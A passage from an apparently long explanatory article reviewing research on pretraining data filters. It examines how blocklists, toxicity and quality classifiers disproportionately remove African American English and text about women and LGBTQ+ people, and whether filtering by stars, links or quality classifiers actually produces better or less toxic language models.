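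Deas and colleagues also ran a second test that mostly avoided the detector. They gave the same filters 11,787 passages from transcribed conversations between AAE speakers, 10,000 sets of hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets labelled AAE. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. The conversations are the study's best sample of everyday AAE, with the grammar but few of the spellings and slang words that mark lyrics and tweets. So the filters seem to penalize the grammar of AAE less than the kinds of text in which it usually appears online. The test had no matching conversations in mainstream English, though, so it can't rule out some penalty for the grammar too. The higher scores for conversations do little to keep AAE in pretraining data, because few transcripts like these exist on the web.

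### Keeping more is not simply better

A developer who wanted more AAE could drop the blocklist, but much of the restored text would be poor training data. Deas and colleagues asked their three speakers whether each text with AAE features would be appropriate for a language model to produce, and whether it reinforced stereotypes.

| | C4 | C4 without the blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate for a model to produce | 28.9% | 48.1% |
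| Reinforces stereotypes | 24.5% | 40.7% |

The blocklist partly did what its users wanted, but the speakers still judged more than a quarter of the AAE it left to be inappropriate. Many of those texts contained blocked words with asterisks or altered spellings, which a word list doesn't match. The percentages are uncertain because the speakers had little agreement on what was appropriate, and on stereotypes they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Deas and colleagues expected this and deliberately left both terms undefined because they wanted each person's own view.

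Much of the AAE that remains after filtering may not come from AAE speakers. The speakers who reviewed C4 texts judged that 51% of those in which they found AAE features were unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and some of the others were advertisements, such as a company's post that urged readers to "ball out" by clicking on a link. At least 12% of the documents labelled AAE in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this mixture might learn its AAE from song lyrics, spam and imitation.

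Black Americans also differ in how they want a model to write. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) found that participants tended to want mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. A model can understand a dialect without writing in it, and text that nobody would want a model to produce could still help it understand people. Deas and colleagues recommend that developers choose sources of AAE carefully and involve its speakers, which is more work than loosening a filter.

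### Several filters in a row

Most pages go through more than one filter, so modest differences in removal rates can compound. Suppose each filter keeps 95% of the documents it receives in one variety of English and 80% of those in another, regardless of what earlier filters removed. After n filters, 0.95^n of the first variety's documents and 0.80^n of the second's remain.

| Filters in a row | First variety left | Second variety left | Second variety's size relative to the first, compared with the start |
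|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 42% |

After three filters, the corpus has lost about a seventh of the first variety and almost half of the second. A developer who tested each filter separately would see a gap of 15 percentage points each time and might accept it, without noticing that the three filters together produce a gap of 35 points.

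The calculation assumes that the filters remove different documents. If all three removed the same pages, the later filters would remove nothing more, and the second variety would stay at 80%. Real filters fall somewhere in between. A blocklist and a toxicity classifier probably overlap a lot on AAE because the same words trigger both, whereas language and educational-quality filters respond to other features. Soldaini and colleagues found that Dolma's toxicity filters and its other filters removed largely different text, which suggests that losses can multiply in practice, though they didn't measure this by dialect.

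Selection against AAE can continue after pretraining. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less often on average for AAE texts than for mainstream ones, and frequently gave the AAE texts lower scores.

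## Do toxicity filters remove text about women and minorities?

A filter that removes African American English (AAE) removes text written by a group of people. Filters can also remove text about a group, and one can happen without the other. For example, a report on a same-sex marriage bill is about gay people even if a straight journalist wrote it. A toxicity filter would probably keep a lesbian engineer's page on bridge design, although its author belongs to a minority.

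Most of the evidence on women and on religious and sexual minorities concerns text that mentions them rather than text they wrote, because mentions are much easier to count than authors. Dodge and colleagues regard guessing a writer's identity as infeasible and ethically questionable, so they counted words that refer to groups instead. *AboutMe* avoided this problem by using pages where people describe themselves, but it tested quality and language filters, not toxicity filters.

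### Identity words and the C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues searched C4, with and without its blocklist, for 22 sets of identity words, such as "Muslim", "woman", "Latino" and "gay". For each set they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal, which amounts to

PMI = log [ P(removed | page mentions the word) / P(removed) ]

A score of zero means that the blocklist removes pages with the word at its average rate, about 8%. If it removed 32% of the pages with some word, the ratio inside the brackets would be 4. The score ranks words by how strongly they are associated with removal, but it isn't a removal rate.

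The five highest-ranked words were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Words for racial and ethnic groups ranked lower. That "heterosexual" ranked so high suggests that the blocklist removes these pages more because they also contain sexual vocabulary than because they mention minorities. The comparison with race is imprecise, because searches for "black" and "white" would also match pages about black coffee and white wine, which dilute any effect on pages about people.

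Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" that the blocklist had removed. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With a sample this small, either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

Most of the removed documents were offensive or sexual, the material the blocklist was meant to catch. But when about a fifth to a third of the removals on one subject are mistakes, the filter still removes a lot of ordinary writing on it. Some of the other losses are harder to foresee. For example, Dodge and colleagues found that one group of removed documents was about infant care.

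### Famous people and seven filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on the same text, counting mentions of named people instead of identity words. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used software to find people's names in each sample and match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to get each person's gender and origin. The samples averaged 128,000 mentions each, and 79% of the mentions were of men.

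The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
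| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText as reference | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The blocklist, the fastText classifier and profanity-check all removed mentions of women at a clearly higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always do this, which slightly overstates the results. Hatebase removed a slightly smaller share of mentions of Western women than of post-colonial men, and Perspective removed too few mentions to support any comparison (0.11% of mentions of post-colonial women, or about six per sample).

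The gaps in removal rates are large as ratios, but they change the makeup of the corpus only slightly. Women received 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering. Applying the blocklist's removal rates to the counts lowers that share to 21.2%. The classifier trained on OpenWebText, which removes far more text and removes mentions of men at the highest rate, would raise it to 24.7%. Women's low share before filtering is a bigger concern than the effect of either filter, and it is partly because Wikidata itself lists far more men.

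The test also differs from real filtering because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to single sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted every page that contained a listed word. If a long interview with an actress mentions one nude scene, the test removes only that sentence, but C4's filter removes the whole interview, including what it says about other people. The 4.2% is therefore probably too low for C4, and nobody has checked whether the gap between men and women would grow or shrink if whole pages were removed. A count of famous people is also a poor measure of how much text about women in general is lost, since a page about maternity leave may not name anyone.

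### How much of the gap is pornography?

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions the toxicity filters removed. For men, the most common occupations were much the same as in all mentions, namely actor, writer and politician. For Western women, the occupation removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations overall. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five among the removed mentions.

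So at least part of the gap exists because women are named in pornography more often than men are, and the filters remove pornography. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this isn't necessarily bad. But their table only ranks occupations, so we can't tell from it whether pornography explains most of the gap or a small part of it. They could easily find out from the data they already have by recalculating the removal rates without pornographic performers.

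The five most common matches for the C4 blocklist were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The sentences were chosen because they name a famous person, so many of the matches for "dick" are probably men called Dick. If so, the blocklist's rate for men includes a good number of harmless sentences about politicians and broadcasters, and the gap for text that is actually sexual is wider than it appears in the table.

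Hatebase's most common matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A filter that uses Hatebase could therefore flag a biography for saying who someone was "married to", and almost any history of abolition for containing "slave".

### Do the filters agree with each other?

Toxicity classifiers often flag different sentences, which suggests that toxicity is not a clear property of a text. Across the samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the fastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, and fastText flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. Together, those two classifiers flagged roughly 3,860 different sentences, and both flagged about a quarter of them.

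One reading is that all the classifiers flag a small core of text, which Perspective picks out at a high threshold, while the result for a much larger amount of text depends on which tool the developer uses. The two word lists differ in a similar way, since one mostly catches words about sex and the other mostly catches words about race.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filters remove toxic text as a side effect. The classifier trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, so it was more likely to keep flagged sentences than others. The same was true of the classifier trained on Wikipedia, which kept 85% of all sentences and either 93.5% (according to the paper's text) or 90.5% (according to its table) of the flagged ones.

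This fits the earlier finding that Reddit's voters let plenty of toxic pages through. It also means that toxicity can't explain why the OpenWebText classifier removes mentions of men. The reason is probably subject matter, perhaps because so many mentions of men are in sports results and lists.

### The 2026 audit

An audit from June 2026 went back to words for groups, including some that the earlier studies had hardly covered. It ran four pretraining filters over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or a region of origin. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen what a finished chatbot reads and writes. The table gives the share of sentences that each pretraining filter flagged. (Cisgender people are those who aren't transgender, and HateBERT is a language model adapted to detect abuse.)

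| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| fastText classifier used for Dolma | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Among the pretraining filters, only the blocklist shows a large difference. Dolma's classifier and Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people. The audit's overall claim that marginalised groups are over-flagged "across systems" therefore describes the guardrails better than the pretraining filters.

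The audit's identity rates are much higher than the 2 to 4% in the test of famous people, mainly because they come from sentences that at least one automated system had already flagged. They don't mean that the blocklist would remove three quarters of web text about transgender people.

This selection also makes the comparison between groups less reliable. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences about each group, and the blocklist flags 50 from each. Suppose other systems flag a further 53 sentences about cisgender people but only 15 about transgender people. Among sentences flagged by at least one system, the blocklist's rate is then 50 out of 103, or 49%, for cisgender people and 50 out of 65, or 77%, for transgender people. These rates nearly match the audit's, even though the blocklist in this example treats the two groups identically. The real blocklist may well flag sentences about transgender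 people more often, since it contains many sexual words and a good deal of pornography uses words for transgender people, but showing this would require its rates for all sentences, flagged or not.

The audit's most extreme result is that the blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, compared with 46.4% for Western Europe. The Central America group must contain at least 400 sentences, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of it, and even one match in a smaller group would round to more than 0.2%. A much smaller group could produce an extreme percentage by chance, and some groups in the audit may be that small. The published percentages for Eastern Europe, for instance, all fit a group of just 63 sentences.

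However, the four hundred sentences appear to come from a handful of websites. Two of the guardrails flagged more than 95% of the group, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8% and Hatebase almost none, as one would expect if the sentences came from near-identical pornographic or escort pages written without insults. Until someone counts the websites, the 99.3% is poor evidence of how the blocklist treats news or travel writing about Guatemala.

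### What people would have kept

Two interns read 500 of the audit's sentences and decided which they would keep in a training corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, 54 for expressing a political viewpoint and 37 for representing a group. One of the 76, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, describes scraping a little rough skin off a wart to make tiny blood clots visible. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as goods and 14 for hate speech or discrimination. The filters had missed some of these, including an advertisement for webcam performers that all four filters let through.

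The interns judged whether a sentence had any value, a more generous standard than most developers would use, so the 88.5% is not the filters' error rate. They wanted to keep one advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but to remove another escort's advertisement as racial objectification. A developer who wants no sexual advertising would remove both. The interns also saw only single sentences, and a harmless sentence may come from a page that isn't worth keeping.

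Other human judges have agreed with the filters much more often. In the test by Mendu and colleagues, two experts agreed with Perspective on 80% of the pages it flagged. Those experts read whole pages, had detailed written definitions, and judged a set with a far higher share of toxic pages than the web, all of which raise agreement. These choices probably explain more of the gap between 80% and 11.5% than the filters do. A fair test would give annotators the developer's definition of toxic text and a random sample of what the filter removed, and none of these studies did quite that.

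### Intended removals and mistakes

Whether a removal counts as a mistake depends on what the developer was trying to remove. C4's developers wanted to exclude offensive language, so a pornographic page is clearly something they meant to remove, even if removing it also takes a woman's name out of the corpus. Removing a legislative debate on same-sex marriage is just as clearly a mistake. Sex education falls between the two. It is sexual, and the blocklist was written to catch sexual words, but few developers would say they meant to exclude text about contraception from their training data.

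Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count "topical" pages, which discuss a sensitive subject without promoting harm. The table shows these pages as a share of each corpus, which gives a rough idea of how many of them the blocklist removes.

| Subject of topical pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
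| Illegal activities | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Cleaning a crawl removes shops and spam, so informative pages should make up a larger share of what remains. In C4, that share roughly doubled for every subject except sex, where it didn't change. In FineWeb, which has different filters, sexual topics rose about as much as the others. C4's blocklist therefore probably removed about half of the sexual health and relationship pages it would otherwise have kept. This inference relies on rounded percentages and one model's labels, but the pattern is hard to explain another way.

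The blocklist seems to have removed less of the health information on other subjects, because a page on recovering from an eating disorder, for example, needn't contain any listed word. Classifiers may still flag such a page. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a filter that removes an article on suicide prevention because it repeatedly mentions self-harm.

Perspective has wrongly flagged text with no sexual or violent content. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a study of people talking to a chatbot, found that Perspective flagged an answer recommending feminist books, including Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. It also flagged a statement that the erasure of bisexual people is a serious issue in society.

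The likely cause, as with AAE, is the amount of abuse aimed at minorities in the training examples. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested Perspective and four other moderation services by changing only the identity word in a sentence and comparing the scores. Words for LGBTQ+ people raised scores the most, with "gay" adding an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increases for women and Black people were small, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. In one of the hate-speech datasets they used, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral word for a minority were labeled hate speech, so a classifier trained on it could do well by treating the word itself as evidence of hate speech.

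Perspective handled neutral identity words better than most of its rivals did. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of harmless texts that each service had flagged, and attributed 6% of Perspective's errors and 27% of Microsoft's to these words. Slurs were a more common cause of Perspective's errors, accounting for 23%.

People also find slurs hard to judge, because the same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 tweets by non-binary users and made versions of each with different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each version was harmful. They called 15.5% harmful if the writer belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the writer didn't.

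For 464 of the texts, the wording made it clear that the writer was a member of the group, as when someone writes "us". Annotators judged only 8% of the texts that Perspective flagged in this set to be harmful. The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful, so even a careful classifier would have had low precision. Perspective seems to have flagged a little under a fifth of the harmless texts. Dorn and colleagues had also chosen tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, rated as highly toxic, which makes the set harder to classify than ordinary writing.

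A blocklist does worse on such text because it removes every page with a listed slur, including a memoir by someone who was called that slur at school. Telling a language model who wrote the text helps somewhat. With that information and four worked examples, the precision of Meta's Llama 2 on texts by group members rose from 0.19 to 0.40. As with dialect, though, a filter can seldom get that information from a web page.

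Some developers would remove reclaimed slurs even if they knew who wrote them, because they don't want a model to use those words. They would be right, by their own standard, to remove the harmless tweets in Dorn and colleagues' dataset. A developer who wants the model to understand how gay and transgender people talk to each other would consider removing them a mistake.

Lists of blocked websites can remove text by minorities as well as text about them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that commonly used lists wrongly include popular blogging platforms. If the lesbian engineer had published her page about bridges on one of these platforms, a filter using such a list would remove it.

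## Do popularity and quality filters make better models?

Developers accept the loss of ordinary writing because they expect filtered data to produce a better model. The cleanest test of this expectation for a popularity signal used GitHub stars.

### Stars and working programs

BigCode, an open collaboration that builds models for writing code, wanted to know whether popular projects contain better code. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how it trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript. The baseline model's training set was 268 gigabytes. Another model's set included only files from projects with at least five stars, about 83 gigabytes. Both models trained on 118 billion tokens, so the second trained on each file more times.

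The table gives the baseline's score first and the star-filtered model's second. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, and pass@100 is the estimated chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. For the last column, the models had to reproduce a missing line of code exactly.

| Language | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@100 | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 35% → 30% | 54% → 49% | 64% → 54% |
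| JavaScript | 33% → 30% | 64% → 59% | 61% → 57% |
| Python | 36% → 31% | 67% → 63% | 42% → 37% |

Ben Allal and colleagues reported that pass@100 fell by 3 to 6 points. Scores for one and ten attempts also fell in every language. None of the three other filters BigCode tried lowered pass@100 by more than two points.

The star filter also removed far more data than the others, so the model may simply have run short of text. Ben Allal and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the star-filtered model fell behind on HumanEval early in training. A model that is short of data should keep up at first and fall behind once it starts repeating files. If a token is about three characters of code, the starred files would have lasted roughly the first quarter of the run. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one training run for each filter and doesn't explain what starred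 code lacks. Starred code may lack variety, since more than 40% of the files came from projects with no stars.

The star-filtered model did slightly better at one task, writing descriptions of Python functions. Ben Allal and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which was 32% Python instead of 28%. Even with the extra Python, it was worse at writing Python programs.

Dolma, however, reports a result that seems to favour popularity filters. It compared two sets of rules for filtering the code in its corpus. The first removed licence notices and files made up mostly of numbers, and the second, larger set also removed projects with few or no stars. Models trained on code filtered with the larger set predicted code better and scored higher on the paper's tests.

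But the larger set of rules also removed files with too few or too many comments and web pages with little code. BigCode found that a similar rule about comments raised HumanEval scores by up to two points, so the other rules could have hidden a loss from the stars rule. The Dolma team also didn't measure whether its models could write working programs, the ability BigCode found was harmed by filtering on stars. Repeating the Dolma test with only the stars rule removed would settle the matter, but nobody has published such a test.

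Some developers still use stars to select particular kinds of data. *Seed-Coder* rates individual files with a model, but it also collected 74 million records of programmers' changes to their code, using only projects that had at least 100 stars and met minimums for copies, changes and days of activity. Popular projects are probably more likely to have a long history of changes, which is a reason to select them even if their code is no better.

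### Links, votes and examples of good text

The closest equivalent for web pages is *DataComp-LM*, which fixed the model, training method and tests, and varied only the data. Its main score averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

The researchers tested link popularity by sorting pages into five groups according to the PageRank of each page's host, then training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each group. The five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, and the one trained on the group with the highest PageRank came last. A model trained on a random sample of all pages scored 27.8. The gaps are small, and the researchers had too little computing power to measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. Still, if links pointed to useful pages, the top group should have done better.

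The researchers trained several quality classifiers, each with different examples of good text. They kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. MMLU, in the third column, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%.

| Examples of good text | Main score | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
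| Instructions with answers, and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Reddit links (OpenWebText2) | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained without a quality classifier, apparently under the same settings, has a main score of 38.3. By that comparison, all three older choices made the model worse. The classifier trained only on Reddit links, the closest to a popularity filter, did the most harm.

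Votes helped select some of the training examples for the best classifier. The researchers paired each ELI5 question with its highest-voted answer, and used the pair only if that answer had a score of at least 5 and the post had at least three comments. But they chose ELI5 for its question-and-answer format, and they mixed these examples with 100,000 from a collection of instructions written partly by OpenAI's models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the format, and a classifier trained on ELI5 answers that nobody upvoted might have done just as well.

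The researchers also found that people's judgements of quality did little to help identify good training data. This casts doubt on popularity filters, since an upvote is a much hastier judgement than a considered rating.

The choice of examples matters in other languages too. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) reports that filtering German text with a classifier trained on a German translation of DataComp-LM's examples improved a model's scores in German. Filtering with a classifier trained on educational pages in the style of FineWeb-Edu did no better than leaving the text unfiltered.

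### What a quality classifier selects

A quality classifier can raise a model's benchmark scores without making the model better at predicting text like the classifier's examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 350 million parameters and several sets of examples, called reference corpora. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with two of the corpora, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference corpus itself less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

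The reason lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference and web documents, gives document x the score

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such a document is in the reference corpus and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 10% of the reference corpus and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the reference corpus and 0.1% of the web. The articles score 0.67 and the physics problems 0.91. A strict filter keeps the physics problems and drops the articles, although the reference corpus has ten times as many articles. A high score therefore means that a page is unlike the rest of the web, as well as like the examples.

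Web pages chosen by a quality classifier can be better training data than the reference corpus used to train the classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one model directly on a reference corpus and another on the 1% of web pages ranked highest by a classifier trained on that corpus. The first model answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, and the second answered 53.8%. Similarly, DataComp-LM found that adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and other trusted sources to its best filtered data lowered the main score from 31.1 to 29.9, although adding the same sources to C4 improved the models trained on it.

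Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and that developers should see it as a way to match training data to their tests. Their results support the second point, since ARC-Easy scores were highest when ARC-Easy itself was the reference corpus.

### When no filter is best

These experiments don't settle how strict a filter should be. In DataComp-LM, keeping 10% of pages gave a better main score than keeping 20% (41.0 against 38.7). But the researchers started with so much text that even the strict filter left enough to train the model in about one pass through the data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens when developers have far more computing power and have to reuse their text.

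The researchers didn't have the resources to train on all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens, applied five filters to it, and trained models on each result until more training no longer seemed to help. The table shows the share of the text each filter left. The last column, calculated from those shares, gives the number of times a model would go through the remaining text in a training run of 10 billion tokens.

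| Filter | Share of text left | Tokens left | Passes in 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (the full DataComp-LM filter) | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

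With little training, models trained on unfiltered text performed worst. At 330 million parameters or more, they eventually outperformed models trained on any of the five filtered versions. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never caught up with most of those trained on filtered text, and showed no sign of doing so.

The measure was average loss on three collections that are clean by the usual standards: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of textbook-like documents written by a language model. The models trained on everything, including spam and pages in other languages, became better at predicting filtered English text than the models trained only on that kind of text. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

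Having only 14 million tokens does not fully explain the strictest filter's poor result. Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left, and the unfiltered text still did better.

### Computing power per document

The best filter depends on how much computing power a developer has for each available document. A developer who can train on only one page in 50 should filter very strictly, because every page of spam takes the place of a good one. Strict filtering gains nothing if there is enough computing power to train on the good pages 100 times. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating text brought diminishing returns after about four passes. By then, an unseen page of middling quality may improve the model more than another pass over an excellent one.

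The model's size matters as well, because a small model has little room for patterns it doesn't need. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that can store r patterns. If the data contains ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest error the model can reach is

error = σ²_(r+1) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

A model with too little room loses the weaker patterns, some of which may come from the good text. When r is at least ρ, all the patterns fit and the junk does no harm. The result assumes that the model can distinguish the kinds of text, which seems reasonable for spam and recipes but less so for a true story and a convincing false one.

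They also deliberately added extra web pages to the sample after shuffling the words in each. The shuffled pages hurt the smallest model but slightly improved the model of 330 million parameters, except when they outnumbered the originals eight to one, and that run may have been too short. A shuffled page still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together. Pages of random letters were mostly harmless to large models, though not generally useful.

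False statements in ordinary prose should do more damage, since they are harder to recognize as junk. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to check whether the pages supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting pages were at least ten times as common as contradicting ones. This was a brief check in subjects such as astronomy and world religions, and the ratio could be much lower for topics like diet advice.

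At current training scales, developers still have good reason to keep some filters. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, training on unfiltered text beat training on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, at least 24,000 times larger than the samples they tested. They estimate that the unfiltered crawl would produce the better model at around 10³⁰ calculations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. The experiments didn't include newer model designs, artificial training text or post-training, all of which could change that threshold.

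Developers who use very strict filters run short of data much sooner. DCLM-Baseline contains 3.8 trillion tokens. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on 15 trillion, which would take about four passes through DCLM-Baseline, the point at which repeating data starts to become less useful. A developer training at that scale already has a reason to loosen the filter, but is still far from needing to remove it entirely.

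Mohri and colleagues measured only loss and performance on a few question-answering tests. Their experiments don't show whether a model trained on unfiltered data would be more abusive, or whether post-training could correct it, so they give developers who filter to reduce abusive output no reason to stop.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these results are scores on a short list of benchmarks. The eight in *TBDFiltering*, for example, cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. DataComp-LM's 53 tasks add trivia, arithmetic, law school admission questions and reading comprehension. Nearly all of the text in these benchmarks is standard, edited English. A model could become much worse at following a forum argument, or a message in African American English, without scoring lower on them.

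The filters also favour text that helps models do well on the tests. A classifier trained on explanations and answered questions finds pages that help a model answer questions, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects text suited to schools. When the DataComp-LM researchers removed text that overlapped with MMLU questions from their corpus, the model's score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But a filter that improves test scores doesn't necessarily improve a model's other abilities.

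Results can even reverse with a wider measure. DataComp-LM compared four corpora on its benchmarks, and RefinedWeb came out ahead of RedPajama, Dolma and C4. The Dolma paper had compared the same corpora, among others, by how well small models trained on them predicted text from hundreds of sources. On that measure, the models trained on RefinedWeb and C4 did poorly. Those trained on Dolma and RedPajama did better, probably because these two corpora include books, scientific papers and code as well as web pages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

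Nait Saada and colleagues tested more directly whether quality classifiers select text that is better in general. If so, a model trained on high-scoring text should also learn to predict low-scoring text well, perhaps even better than a model trained on the low-scoring text itself. This happened when the researchers made bad text artificially by scrambling some of the documents, but not when they ranked real web pages with a quality classifier. The scores seem to reflect style and subject more than quality, which fits what happened to the quilters' pages and the school newspapers.

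Few studies of quality filters report on toxicity or fairness. DataComp-LM leaves fairness to future work but includes some tests of its largest model. That model produced about as much toxic text as three comparable models and was worse at recognising toxic comments, with 53% accuracy against 56% to 74%. The other models differed in more than their filters, so the filter may not have caused the difference. In a 2023 experiment, quality filtering raised both test scores and toxic output.

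Developers can learn some of this without training a model. *Seed-Coder* compared the quality scores it used to filter web pages about code across different types of website. Online shops and documentation scored high because they were neatly laid out, while forums scored low even when the discussions were valuable. *Seed-Coder* treated this as a bias in its scoring and tried to correct it.

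## Does removing toxic text make a model less toxic?

The usual argument for a toxicity filter is that a model trained on less abuse will produce less of it. Experiments with base models mostly support this, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure toxic output.

### How researchers measure toxic output

Most studies use RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Gehman and colleagues made from 100,000 sentences in OpenWebText. They scored sentences with Perspective API and took 25,000 from each quarter of its scale, because a random sample would have included too few toxic ones. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long, as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic. The other 77,000 look harmless, though many come from sentences that become toxic in the second half.

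A model continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective scores every continuation. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures pick out the worst of 25 attempts, so they make toxic output sound more frequent than it is. GPT-2, for example, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. If every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic, then

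toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^25

and a value of 0.48 would mean that p was only 2.6%. (Some prompts are far more provocative than others, so the true average is probably higher.)

Gehman and colleagues also used the test to check whether training data affects toxicity. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents. With non-toxic documents, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, and with toxic documents it rose to 0.77. This is good evidence that models pick up toxicity from their training data, but it isn't quite a test of filtering, because GPT-2 had already been trained on toxic pages.

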